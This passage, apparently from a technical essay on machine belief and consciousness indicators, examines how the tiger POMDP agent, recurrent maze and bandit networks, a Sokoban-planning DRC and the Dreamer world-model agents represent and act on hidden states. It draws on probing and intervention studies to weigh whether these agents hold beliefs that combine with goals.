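The agent certainly has a state that represents the world and changes with evidence. We can find this state without a probe, and the agent clearly uses it, because changing the stored 0.85 to 0.97 would make the agent open a door instead of listening.

The belief state and a separate goal together determine the action only if the agent can replan. A new penalty immediately changes the choice of an agent with a planner, without trial and error, but an agent following a stored policy won't change its choice until someone recomputes the policy.

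The estimate b does not depend on the rewards, so it can serve any goal stated in terms of the same doors and the same tiger. If the agent instead earned 10 points for finding the tiger, it could replan using the same 0.85 and would open the left-hand door. The exact belief state is therefore less tied to one task than an estimate that training has shaped around a single reward. But the agent has no goals or thoughts about anything except which door the tiger is behind, and it has no system of other beliefs for this one to join. Although Kaelbling and colleagues' method will solve any small POMDP that a designer writes down, the agent it produces is not general.

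The tiger agent fails the last test, which is whether assessing an estimate's reliability can change the estimate. Suppose the growls alternate between left and right twenty times in a row. If the agent's hearing were as good as its model assumes, it would still be undecided after twenty growls in only about one game in 860,000. A person would suspect their ears long before then. The agent's probability returns to 0.5 after every pair, and it keeps listening, at a penalty each time. It does calculate how surprising each growl is, through the divisor Pr(o | a, b), but it uses the result only to make the probabilities add up to 1. If a designer added "my hearing is faulty" to the list of hidden states, the agent would raise the probability of that state by the same arithmetic it uses for the tiger, but it could detect only the kinds of fault the designer had included.

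## Recurrent agents that learn to track what they cannot see

The tiger agent can work out its probabilities only because a designer told it how often its hearing is right. Most reinforcement-learning agents get no such figures. They start with random weights and learn from their observations and rewards, and if something important is out of view they need a memory of what they observed earlier. The usual choice is a recurrent neural network, which keeps a vector of numbers called the hidden state and recomputes it at every step:

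hₜ = u(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The function u computes the new hidden state hₜ from the old one, the agent's last action and the latest observation, and training sets the weights inside u. The belief update in the tiger problem takes the same kinds of input, but Bayes' rule and the designer's model determine it completely, whereas u could turn out to be almost any function. The hidden state is an agent state in the sense of *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, as is anything else that an agent updates step by step, from a list of its last four observations to the exact belief state. A recurrent network's hidden state could end up close to either, depending on training.

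### Why a reward can teach a network to remember

In a maze shaped like a T, the agent starts at the foot of a long corridor, where a signal shows whether the treasure lies up or down from the junction at the far end. The signal then disappears, and every square of the corridor looks the same. The agent gets 4 points for finding the treasure and loses 0.1 for walking into a wall.

Suppose a network learns to estimate the value of each action from its hidden state, but its memory loses the signal on the way to the junction. The hidden state there is then the same whichever signal came first, so the network has to give "go up" a single value. Going up earns 4 points half the time and nothing the other half, so the best single estimate is 2, which is wrong by 2 points on every run. The error can shrink only if the hidden state at the junction differs between the two cases. The learning algorithm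 traces the error back through the earlier steps and adjusts the weights that control the memory, which strengthens whatever preserved a trace of the signal without anyone having to tell the network that there is a hidden fact to remember.

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, measured how far this goes. They trained five types of recurrent network on this maze and on some harder tasks, including one where the agent climbs a mountain with only a noisy reading of its altitude. The researchers had a full model of each task, though the agents did not, so they could calculate the true belief state at every step, or approximate it, and compare it with the hidden state. Their measure was mutual information, which for discrete quantities is

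I(h; b) = Σ p(h, b) log₂ [ p(h, b) / (p(h) p(b)) ]

This is the number of bits one learns about the belief state b by looking at the hidden state h. It is zero if the two are unrelated.

In a maze with a corridor of length 50, mutual information and reward rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.82. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits of mutual information, and none with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. In the other tasks the correlation was weaker, between 0.53 and 0.60.

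The maze has 51 positions and two places for the treasure, which makes 102 possible states, so identifying the exact state takes log₂ 102, or 6.67, bits. The best networks therefore tracked nearly everything. Only one of those bits concerns the treasure, and an agent that can recognise the junction needs to remember only that one. The rest give the agent's position in the corridor, which matters because the network learns values. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.98, 4 points are worth only about 1.5 when they are 50 steps away, so an accurate value estimate requires something like a count of the steps. Lambrechts and colleagues point out that estimating values usually requires a richer summary of the past than choosing actions does.

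This also means that 5 bits doesn't show whether the network remembers the signal, since position alone could supply 5.67 bits. The reward is better evidence. Nothing at the junction shows where the treasure is, so an agent that reliably finds it must be using a memory of the signal.

The researchers then added hidden quantities that drifted at random and had no effect on reward, and gave the network noisy readings of them. As training went on, the hidden state carried less information about these quantities and more about those that affected reward. Training for reward therefore produces an estimate of the part of the belief state that matters for reward.

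### Learning by prediction instead

Some researchers doubt that reward alone can teach a network a rich summary of its situation in harder settings. Gangwani, Lehman and colleagues (2019) argue in *Learning Belief Representations for Imitation Learning in POMDPs* that reward is generally too weak a signal for this, citing a 2018 comparison with networks that received the true state during training. They propose also training the memory to predict past and future observations.

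A recurrent network can learn to track what it cannot see by prediction alone, without any reward. In *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018) had an agent move at random through simulated rooms and mazes while a recurrent network learned to predict its next observations. They then trained a second network to decode the agent's position from the first network's hidden state, without letting this training change the first network. In a simple grid room where the agent could see only the nearest squares, the decoded position was at first spread over many squares. When a wall came into view at step 32, the spread shrank to three neighbouring squares. So the hidden state reflected how uncertain the position was, as a belief state should.

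The hidden state did not reflect everything the agent had seen, however. When objects lay at random places in a room, their positions dropped out as soon as the agent turned away. Guo and colleagues suspected that this happened because the positions hardly affected later observations. They built a room where touching an object sent the agent back to its starting point, and there the network retained the objects' positions after they went out of view. With the best method, the error in reading them out fell from 0.164 to 0.086.

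An estimate learned this way does not depend on any particular reward, which makes it a better candidate for use across many goals. Dreamer, the subject of the next section, makes use of this independence. But in Guo and colleagues' experiments the agent moved at random, so the estimate did not guide its actions.

### When the hidden fact is the task itself

A network can also use its memory to learn about the task it faces. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks on families of small tasks, an approach known as meta-learning. In one family, each game gives the agent twenty choices between two slot machines, whose payout probabilities stay fixed during a game but change between games. The network's weights also stay fixed during a game, so the agent can find the better machine only by keeping track of its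 results in its hidden state.

Mathematicians know the Bayes-optimal way to play, meaning that no strategy does better on average over the games the player might face. The optimal player counts the wins and losses on each slot machine and uses the counts to score each machine on both its likely payout and the benefit of learning more about it. Across ten prediction tasks and four slot-machine tasks, the trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal player.

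The researchers also tested whether the network and the optimal player work in similar ways internally. They trained a map from the network's hidden states to the optimal player's counts. The optimal player, starting from those counts, nearly always responded as the network did. The reverse map, from counts to hidden states, was less accurate. The optimal predictor of a coin is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, but the network may be in two different states, because its training doesn't penalise it for storing the order, even though it doesn't need it.

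In the slot-machine tasks, the hidden states of untrained networks also closely matched the optimal player's states. This is probably because a large random network maps almost every sequence of inputs to a different vector, so its hidden state encodes the whole past even though the network does nothing sensible with it. Information can therefore be present in a hidden state without being useful to the agent.

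The distinction between state beliefs and model beliefs is also less clear in the trained networks, because they keep an estimate of each machine's payout rate in fast-changing activity and can revise it within a few pulls. AdA, an agent described in a later section, does the same over a far larger range of tasks.

### Reading a plan and changing it

Some of the most detailed experiments on how changing the information inside a network affects an agent's behavior use Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in the wrong corner is stuck for good, and thinking ahead helps. The agents in these studies learn through model-free reinforcement learning. They lose 0.1 points per step and gain 1 point for each box they push onto a target and 10 for finishing the puzzle.

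The network, known as a DRC, updates its hidden state three times before each move. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. This layout makes the network unusually easy to study, because researchers can examine what it stores about a particular square.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent will push a box off it and in which direction. The probe uses only that square's 32 numbers, multiplies them by learned weights and picks the answer with the highest total. It is much too simple to solve the puzzle by itself, and similar probes given the raw picture of the board did far worse. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

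Researchers can also use the probe's weights to change the stored answer. Adding the weights for "never" to a square's 32 numbers makes the probe output "never" for that square. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for an arrow at the start of the long route. The agent then took the long route in 90 to 99% of cases, depending on the layout. Random changes of similar size had this effect in about 30% of cases, so disturbing the network is sometimes enough to divert the agent. Attempts to change the route of a box succeeded in 56 to 81% of cases, against 4 to 32% for random changes.

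Those levels were simple and made for the purpose. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar tests on hard standard puzzles. Its probe for box movements could predict over 90% of pushes fifty steps in advance. The table gives each probe's F1 score for predicting the future, where 100 is perfect, and how often changing the stored answer changed the agent's behaviour to match. For the best-case column, the researchers tried every alternative direction or target and counted a success if any worked.

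| What the probe reads | Prediction (F1) | Behaviour changed, average (%) | Behaviour changed, best case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction in which the agent will leave a square | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |

All three probes predict fairly well, but only the one for box movements gives much control over the agent. Later work shows that the probe for the agent's own movements gave little control partly because of flaws in the probe, which weakens the case that the network plans in terms of boxes and that its information about its own route is mostly a by-product. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines each of the network's 96 channels, where a channel is one of a layer's 32 numbers taken across the whole board. Some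 channels directly represent movement in a given direction. Changing the channels for the agent's own movement controlled its behaviour in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for the earlier probe, which had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the agent's route. A failed intervention may therefore mean only that the researchers changed the wrong thing.

The researchers also erased the memory that selected channels carry from one step to the next. Erasing the 59 channels that hold the plan cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they repeated the test with 37 randomly chosen plan channels, which still cut the share by 41.3%.

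### How the network builds its plan

Because individual channels stand for movements, the 2025 study could also interpret the connections between them. In the channel for "box moves right", the connections copy activity from each square to the next square on the right, where a push would move the box. Other connections let a route turn a corner. The network extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. When a route runs into a wall, the wall adds negative values that spread back along the route and erase it, so another route can replace it.

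Where two routes conflict, the channels suppress each other and the stronger one wins. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first and one disappeared within two steps. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both remained. This partly answers a doubt raised in the 2024 paper, which had found no sign that the network weighs several plans before choosing one, though its authors had little confidence in that negative result.

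The connections that extend a route correctly record where a box ends up when the agent pushes it, and they keep the network from planning a push through a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues call them parts of a transition model, which is the T of the tiger problem, though no designer supplied one. An agent trained with a model-free algorithm can evidently have some model beliefs in its weights. The name of the training algorithm therefore doesn't settle whether an agent reasons about the results of its actions, as the milder test for HOT-3 requires.

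### A plan is not quite a belief

The Sokoban experiments are strong evidence that an internal state guides the agent's actions, since the researchers changed the state and the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. But the agent can see the whole board, so it has no hidden facts to estimate, and the state the researchers decoded and changed is a plan.

Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 book *Intention* describes a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list doesn't match the basket, the man has made a mistake, but if the detective's notes don't match it, the notes are wrong. The plan in the Sokoban network is like the shopping list. When Bush and colleagues changed it, the agent followed the new plan and so made it come true. Changing the tiger agent's 0.85 to 0.97 would also change what the agent does, but not where the tiger is.

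Lambrechts and colleagues found estimates of hidden facts in their networks but did not alter them to see what would happen. The Sokoban researchers did alter what they found, but it represented the agent's own future moves. The T-shaped maze provides some of the missing evidence, because an agent can succeed there only by using its memory of a fact about the world. It would still be worth finding the representation of the treasure's location in the hidden state, reversing it, and checking whether the agent turns the other way.

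The experiments also do not show that the planning is general. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's output stage so that it could handle boards of any size. It solved 64 of 484 puzzles that were larger than its training boards in both dimensions. On simple zigzag corridors, it succeeded up to a width of 15 and failed from 16 on, no matter how much extra time it had to compute. In 2025, they found that strengthening the connections that extend routes by a factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40 by 40 level. The planning method therefore carries over to larger puzzles, sometimes with help, but all of these puzzles are Sokoban. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a similar agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it remains an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

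### The four questions put to recurrent agents

The trained networks in the maze, the mountain task and the slot-machine games have a state that represents part of the world and changes with new evidence. Unlike the tiger agent's b, this state leaves out information that didn't help the network during training, and it may include details that don't affect what the agent should do, such as the order of past results.

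These agents do much worse on whether this state combines with a separate goal to select actions. The network in the maze goes straight from its hidden state to the value of each action. If the treasure became a trap, the network would still represent its location correctly, but would keep walking into it until further training lowered the values. The Sokoban agent does somewhat better. It sees where the targets are, so it plans towards them wherever they are, without retraining. But its training fixed the aim of getting boxes onto targets. Taufeeque and colleagues also note that the activity in the plan channels behaves partly like a value estimate, with targets raising it and obstacles lowering it. The same numbers therefore mix what is possible with what is worth doing.

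Most of these estimates are tied to a particular task. In Lambrechts and colleagues' tests, the networks lost information during training that other goals might have needed. Guo and colleagues obtained broader estimates through prediction, but their network forgot objects that had no consequences, whereas a person who noticed a chair in the room could use that fact later for some unforeseen purpose.

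The Bayes-optimal agents fall short on the last question, whether an assessment of reliability can change an estimate. They track their uncertainty about each slot machine well, but *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that such agents are neutral about ambiguity, meaning that they act as if the odds were known even in an unfamiliar situation. The paper describes changes to the training that make agents behave differently when they lack knowledge, so a good estimate alone does not produce this sensitivity.

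The Sokoban agent has a habit that looks closer to self-assessment. Early in a level it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which loses it points. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that these circles tend to begin when the decoded plan is poor, with an F1 score of 51 compared with 68 at the same stage of other games, and that the plan improves faster while the agent circles. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. Circling evidently gives the agent more time to plan when it needs it. This need not involve any judgement about the plan, because the agent may simply make some other move when no route is yet strong enough to trigger a push. HOT-3 also concerns the reliability of perceptions, and the Sokoban agent has no reason to doubt its perceptions because the game always shows the board exactly as it is.

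## Dreamer: a learned world model used to train the policy

Guo and colleagues' network learned to track its surroundings by prediction, but nothing it tracked affected what the agent did. Dreamer, a series of agents from Danijar Hafner and his collaborators, uses what it tracks to choose actions. It learns a world model from its own experience, then trains its policy on experience generated by the model. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version, DreamerV3, which has three neural networks that learn at the same time: the world model, a critic (a value function) and an actor (the policy).

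### The six parts of the world model

Suppose DreamerV3 drives the robot vacuum. Its world model has six parts, each with its own equation. The sign ~ means the program draws a value at random from a probability distribution.

- hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). The recurrent state hₜ is the model's memory. It follows from the previous memory, the previous code and the last action.
- zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ). The encoder takes the memory and the new camera image xₜ, works out a probability for each possible code, and draws one.
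- ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ). The dynamics predictor guesses the code from the memory alone, without the image.
- x̂ₜ ~ p(x̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ). The decoder reconstructs the image from the memory and the code.
- r̂ₜ ~ p(r̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ). The reward predictor estimates the reward from the same two inputs.
- ĉₜ ~ p(ĉₜ | hₜ, zₜ). The continue predictor estimates whether the episode goes on (1) or has ended (0).

A code is a list of discrete variables, each of which takes one of a small set of values. During training, one variable might come to take different values for images of an open door and images of a shut one, but no programmer assigns meanings to the values. The memory hₜ and the code zₜ together form the latent state sₜ = (hₜ, zₜ), which is the actor's only input when it chooses an action.

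### Learning to predict

Training adjusts the world model's weights to make one number, the loss, as small as possible. At each step the loss is

L = 1 × L_pred + 1 × L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

The first term is the prediction loss:

L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | zₜ, hₜ) − ln p(rₜ | zₜ, hₜ) − ln p(cₜ | zₜ, hₜ)

The prediction loss is large when the model gives a low probability to the image, the reward or the continue signal that actually occurred. To keep it small, the latent state has to hold enough information to rebuild the whole image, including parts that don't affect the reward.

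The other two terms compare the encoder's probabilities, which take the image into account, with those of the dynamics predictor, which don't:

L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ])

L_rep = max(1, KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ sg(p(zₜ | hₜ)) ])

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL[q ‖ p] = Σ q(z) ln [ q(z) / p(z) ]

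Suppose the vacuum comes round the corner. From memory, the dynamics predictor gives a 70% chance that the door is open. The camera then shows it shut, and the encoder gives a 99% chance that it is shut. The divergence is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.3) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.7), or about 1.14 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the memory had kept a record of the latch clicking and the predictor had given a 90% chance that the door was shut, the divergence would have been about 0.07 nats. Training to reduce this loss therefore pushes the memory to retain whatever helps to predict the next image.

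The sign sg, for "stop gradient", means that training treats what is inside the brackets as fixed. L_dyn therefore moves the predictor towards the encoder, and L_rep moves the encoder towards the predictor, so that the codes become easier to predict. L_rep has a tenth of the weight of L_dyn because, if it were too strong, the encoder could make its codes perfectly predictable by ignoring the image. The max(1, …) guards against the same failure by switching each term off once the divergence falls below 1 nat. The encoder and predictor also mix 1% of a uniform distribution into their output, so neither can give any option a probability of zero. The researchers added this to prevent spikes in the loss, not to represent uncertainty.

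### Practising in imagination

To train the actor, Dreamer picks moments from its stored experience, computes the latent state at each, and lets the model run on without further images. The actor chooses an action, the memory updates, the dynamics predictor supplies a code in place of the encoder's, and the reward and continue predictors fill in the rest. Each run has a horizon of 16 steps. At every step the program calculates a target for the total reward to come:

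Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ((1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁), with R at the last step equal to the critic's estimate there

Here v is the critic's estimate, γ is the discount factor, 0.997, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0, the target uses the critic's estimate right after the first reward, and if λ is 1, it adds up all the imagined rewards and uses the critic's estimate only at the end. Dreamer trains the critic to predict these targets, and also trains it on stored real experience at 0.3 times the weight.

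The actor learns by increasing the sum of

(Rₜ − vₜ) / max(1, S) × ln π(aₜ | sₜ) + 0.0003 × H

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability with which the actor chose its action. An action that turned out better than the critic expected becomes more likely, and one that turned out worse becomes less likely. S is the gap between high and low returns (the 5th and 95th percentiles), which puts games with large and small scores on the same footing. H measures how varied the actor's choices are, so the last term gives a small bonus for trying different things.

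An imagined run of 16 steps lasts only 0.8 seconds in the video game Minecraft, where DreamerV3 acts 20 times a second. Dreamer accounts for rewards after the run only through the critic's estimate of their discounted total, which it weights by 0.997¹⁶, or about 95%. It therefore trains on many short fragments and never imagines the whole path from an empty inventory to a diamond. The critic gradually learns to include the value of later success in its estimates for earlier moments.

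### One setting for over 150 tasks

Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including 57 Atari games, 30 tasks in 3D mazes and rooms, and 20 simulated robot tasks. They used the same settings for every task, whereas earlier algorithms usually needed tuning for each domain. This was possible partly because they compressed large numbers with the function symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1), which turns 1,000 into 6.9 and −1,000 into −6.9. DreamerV3 beat PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm, in every domain. In the 3D mazes, it outperformed two specialised agents trained on ten times as much data.

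The single setting applies only to the learning algorithm. Each task still gets its own world model, critic and actor, trained from scratch. The 150 tasks therefore show that the learning method is general, but HOT-3 requires a general belief-forming system within one agent. Hafner and colleagues name a single world model for many domains as a direction for future work.

Dreamer's best-known result comes from Minecraft, where players gather materials and make tools in a randomly generated world. The agent earned 1 point for each of twelve items, from a log to a diamond, and gained or lost a hundredth of a point when its health rose or fell. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond. All ten DreamerV3 agents found diamonds within 100 million steps, without human examples or training on easier tasks first. Several strong rival algorithms got as far as the iron pickaxe,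 but none found a diamond.

The researchers made the game easier by letting the agent craft an item with a single action and making blocks break within a few steps. In the normal game, a player holds the mouse button down for hundreds of steps to break a block, which an agent that starts by choosing at random among 25 actions would practically never do.

Another experiment gives more direct evidence on whether Dreamer's estimates are separate from its goals. On 14 tasks, the researchers stopped either the reward and value signals or the image reconstruction signal from shaping the latent states. Performance depended mostly on image reconstruction, which is a goal-neutral task, although by default the reward predictor also influences the latent states. By contrast, the networks that Lambrechts and colleagues trained on reward alone gradually lost information that didn't affect the reward.

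### Dreamer 4 and other successors

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) replaced most of this design in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Dreamer 4 first compresses video into short vectors. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then predicts the next vectors from past vectors and the actions taken. The agent learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game during training. It first imitated the players, then improved by reinforcement learning inside its own model, with the transformer fixed. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field whose current edition covers Dreamer 4, compares this process to the training of language models, which also learn from a large body of human data before being refined by reinforcement learning.

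Dreamer 4 found a diamond in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long episodes and made an iron pickaxe in 29%. These figures are not comparable with DreamerV3's because Dreamer 4 used ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, without faster block breaking, and could not learn from its own mistakes in the game. Practice in imagination helped more with later, harder items than with early ones.

The model is also good enough for people to play in. Human players completed fourteen of the sixteen tasks they tried inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier model tested.

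Dreamer 4 has no recurrent state and works from the last 9.6 seconds of video, which matters for the question of belief. If the vacuum ran on it and had heard the latch click ten seconds ago, that sound would no longer be available. DreamerV3's memory has no such cut-off, though it may lose the click in other ways.

The other feature is a strict separation between the task and the predictions. A signal indicates which of twenty tasks the agent should pursue. The parts of the network that choose actions and estimate rewards receive this signal, but the part that predicts the next images does not. The researchers also trained the predictions only on randomly chosen clips, since selecting clips in which the player succeeded would have made the predictions too optimistic. These measures prevent something close to wishful thinking, in which a person expects things to go well because she wants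 them to.

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares DreamerV3 with R2-Dreamer and NE-Dreamer, two variants without the image decoder. R2-Dreamer's latent state has to match a compressed version of the current image, and NE-Dreamer's has to predict a compressed version of the next one. In the paper's main set-up, the reward predictor, actor and critic are trained on top of the world model without changing it, so the task reward never affects the world model. A vacuum built this way would have the same estimate of the door whatever task it was rewarded for.

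### Is the latent state a belief state?

Engineers often describe the pair of memory and code as a belief state. *ELVIS* (2026) calls it a "compact belief state", and *Biased Dreams* (2026) describes this kind of model as representing a belief state. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) says Dreamer makes "uncertainty-aware" estimates of what the agent cannot fully see.

The name is justified because Dreamer's update has two stages that correspond to the tiger agent's. The tiger agent first predicts the probable state of the world, then reweights that prediction by what it observes. In Dreamer, the memory and the dynamics predictor give probabilities before the image arrives, and the encoder then revises them using the image. A designer gave the tiger agent its probabilities, whereas Dreamer learns to do both stages from experience.

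Learning to predict can also force a network to keep track of probabilities. When a Dreamer agent first faces the tiger's doors, the next growl is equally likely to come from either side. After one growl from the left, the chance that the next also comes from the left is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15, or about 0.75. After two, it is 0.83. To predict these odds correctly, the network's memory must differ between the three cases, so it must contain something equivalent to the tiger agent's probabilities of 0.50, 0.85 and 0.97.

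DreamerV3's 1-nat allowance weakens this pressure in such a small world. A predictor that always gives each side 50% has a divergence of at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is under the threshold, so L_dyn and L_rep would not train it to do better. Training would still favor counting growls, because the reward predictor has to predict whether opening a door will earn 10 points or lose 100, and its loss has no allowance. Camera images usually contain far more unpredictable detail, so the threshold should matter less there.

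Sampling moves Dreamer further from the exact belief state. Suppose a frame is blurred, and the encoder gives "shut" 60% and "open" 40%. It draws one option, say "shut", and passes it to the actor and the memory without the 60%. The memory gets no other information from the image. On the next frame, the same uncertainty might produce "open". A tiger agent that worked this way could not follow the rule of waiting until it is 97% sure, unless the certainty were stored somewhere else.

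Dreamer's code will often be certain even when the state of the world is not. In the tiger problem, the code would only need to record which side the last growl came from, and that is not in doubt. The tiger's location is uncertain, and the memory, which involves no random draw of its own, can hold that uncertainty. Training could also produce a separate code option for blurred frames. So Dreamer's latent state can carry probabilities, but nothing in the design guarantees that it does, and nobody can read them directly from it as they can from the belief state b.

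Some researchers have tried to restore the distribution. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) tests a variant on a game of tag in which the agent must keep several mutually exclusive strategies in mind. The variant keeps and updates many draws, called particles, instead of one. If 60 of 100 particles represent one strategy and 40 represent another, those proportions express the agent's uncertainty. The variant also accounts for the model's uncertainty when it compares possible futures.

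### What the latent states encode

A latent state that can rebuild an image may still misrepresent how the world works. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested this on three toy problems with known physics, such as a cart that must swing a pole upright and balance it. They compared DreamerV3 with two other agents that learn latent models, TD-MPC2 and LeWM. They call a model faithful if predicting the next latent state gives the same result as letting the real system move and then encoding its new state, and if no two different physical states share a latent state.

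To test the first condition, the researchers recorded 1,000 sequences of random actions for each problem. A model saw the start of each sequence and then predicted its own later latent states from the actions alone. The researchers compared these predictions with the latent states that the same model computed when it could see what happened, and a score of 100% means a perfect match. To test the second condition, they trained probes to decode the physical position and velocity of each part.

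On the cart problem, DreamerV3's predictions scored 95.2% after ten steps and 81.9% after thirty when it received the true physical state as input. With images as input, they scored only 63.8% after ten steps, which is within the 16 steps that DreamerV3 simulates during training. Across the three problems, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 often earned high rewards despite poor predictions.

The probes showed that all three agents encoded position well, with errors mostly 0 to 7% as large as those of a control probe trained on scrambled data. Velocity errors were 3 to 22% as large as the control's, and were much larger with images as input than with the true state. A single image shows where the pole is but not how fast it is moving, so the network has to infer the speed from several images. Supplying the true velocity did not help DreamerV3, perhaps because the velocity reached its encoder but not its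 dynamics predictor, while it greatly improved the other two agents' predictions.

Dreamer's state beliefs, about where things are now, are better than its model beliefs, about what will happen next. The results are a reason not to infer good model beliefs from good performance. But they cover only three simple, fully predictable systems, and the tests used random actions, so the models had to predict situations that a trained agent may rarely enter. A model that is wrong about a wildly spinning pole may still be accurate enough for the moves its actor makes.

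Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest two explanations for how the agents succeed anyway. Training on reward may allow shortcuts that work for the one task, or the policy and value networks may have learned aspects of the dynamics that the explicit model lacks. If the second is right, some of Dreamer's knowledge of its world is in the actor, in a form that only the actor can use.

### A policy that does not look ahead

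The main difficulty in treating Dreamer as an agent that acts on its beliefs about what will happen is that it doesn't use its predictions to choose actions in the real environment. It updates its memory, encodes the image and draws an action from the actor, "without lookahead", as Hafner and colleagues put it. The dynamics and reward predictors, which estimate where an action leads and what reward it brings, shaped the actor earlier, during training. Under the milder test for HOT-3, a system must select its actions by reasoning about their results, and Dreamer seems to do that reasoning in training, before it selects an action.

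One view is that the actor is a compiled habit. It resembles the tiger agent's plan graph, which made the right choices but couldn't work them out again. If kitchen dust stopped earning points and an engineer corrected the vacuum's reward predictor by hand, the vacuum would still go to the kitchen on the next run, because the actor doesn't use the reward predictor to choose actions. The actor would need more practice in imagination before its behaviour changed. A later section describes an experiment in which the previous version, DreamerV2, failed to adapt to a change of this kind.

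On the opposite view, acting on a belief requires only that the belief guide the choice, and Dreamer's present latent state does guide its choice. A woman who sees rain and takes her umbrella does not usually imagine the afternoon with and without it first. Her belief still explains what she does, because she would have left the umbrella at home if she had thought it was dry. If acting on a belief required deliberation each time, people would rarely act on their beliefs. Dreamer's latent state explains its actions in the same way. The actor has no other source of information, so if the latent state represented the door as open instead of shut, the vacuum could go to the kitchen instead of the bedroom.

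This reply succeeds for state beliefs on the guidance standard. But it applies equally to the recurrent network in the T-shaped maze, which had no separate world model and also acted on a memory of something it could no longer see. If guidance by the present state is enough, Dreamer's distinctive feature, its model of consequences, makes no difference to whether its states count as beliefs when it acts. The comparison with the umbrella also fails when the facts change. If the woman learns that her umbrella is broken, she leaves it at home that same morning, because her other beliefs can correct her habit, whereas the actor's habit can be corrected only by further training.

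A third position between these depends on what counts as the agent. While Dreamer is still learning, it practices in imagination as well as acting. With the settings for Atari games, the program replays 32 stored steps for each action the agent takes. If a 16-step imagined run starts at each stored step, there are about 500 imagined steps for each real one. This is a kind of instrumental reasoning, since the program tries out actions, predicts their results, scores them with a separate reward predictor and changes what the agent will do. The process is like a chess player working out an opening at home and playing it from memory the next day.

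Most of these imagined rollouts concern other moments, because each training batch combines some of the agent's latest experience with random samples from its past. Dreamer never runs a rollout from its current state to choose its current action. A chess player who meets an unexpected reply can think about the position before moving, whereas Dreamer has to act first and may practise something similar later. Once training stops, this practice stops too, and the agent acts from habit. The compiled-habit verdict therefore seems right for a fully trained Dreamer, while one that is still learning reasons about consequences slowly and indirectly.

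The limitation comes from how Dreamer uses its model. *ELVIS* uses the same kind of model to plan, and MuZero, covered in the next section, searches through predicted futures before each move.

Bach Le's undergraduate thesis, *Exploring the Criteria for Artificial Consciousness* (2026), is one of the few attempts to score DreamerV3 against the indicators of consciousness. Le credits DreamerV3 with four indicators: two for recurrent processing of the input, one for predictive coding, and AE-1, the indicator for agency. Le does not credit it with HOT-3 or any other higher-order indicator. The thesis explains the four credits but not the decision to withhold HOT-3, so that decision adds little evidence. The scoring is also strict in places. For example, Le withholds the indicator for embodiment, which requires a system to model how its outputs affect its inputs and to use that model in perception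 or control. DreamerV3 has a fair claim to this indicator because it predicts its next input partly from its last action.

### The four questions put to Dreamer

Dreamer keeps a state that represents the world and updates it with each new image. Probes recover positions from this state accurately and velocities less accurately. The actor chooses actions from this state alone, so we know that the state as a whole controls the action. For the Sokoban network, researchers had to establish this by intervention. The probes cannot show which parts of Dreamer's state affect the action.

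Dreamer's design comes closer than its performance to combining the state with a separate goal. One predictor in its model estimates what will follow from an action and another estimates what that outcome is worth, which is the division the belief-and-desire standard requires. But the two are combined only during training, and a finished DreamerV3 has its goal built into the actor. Dreamer 4 goes a little further, since for the twenty tasks it has practised, a new task signal immediately changes its actions without changing its predictions. In the diamond test, however, the researchers supplied the sequence of tasks that led from one item to the next.

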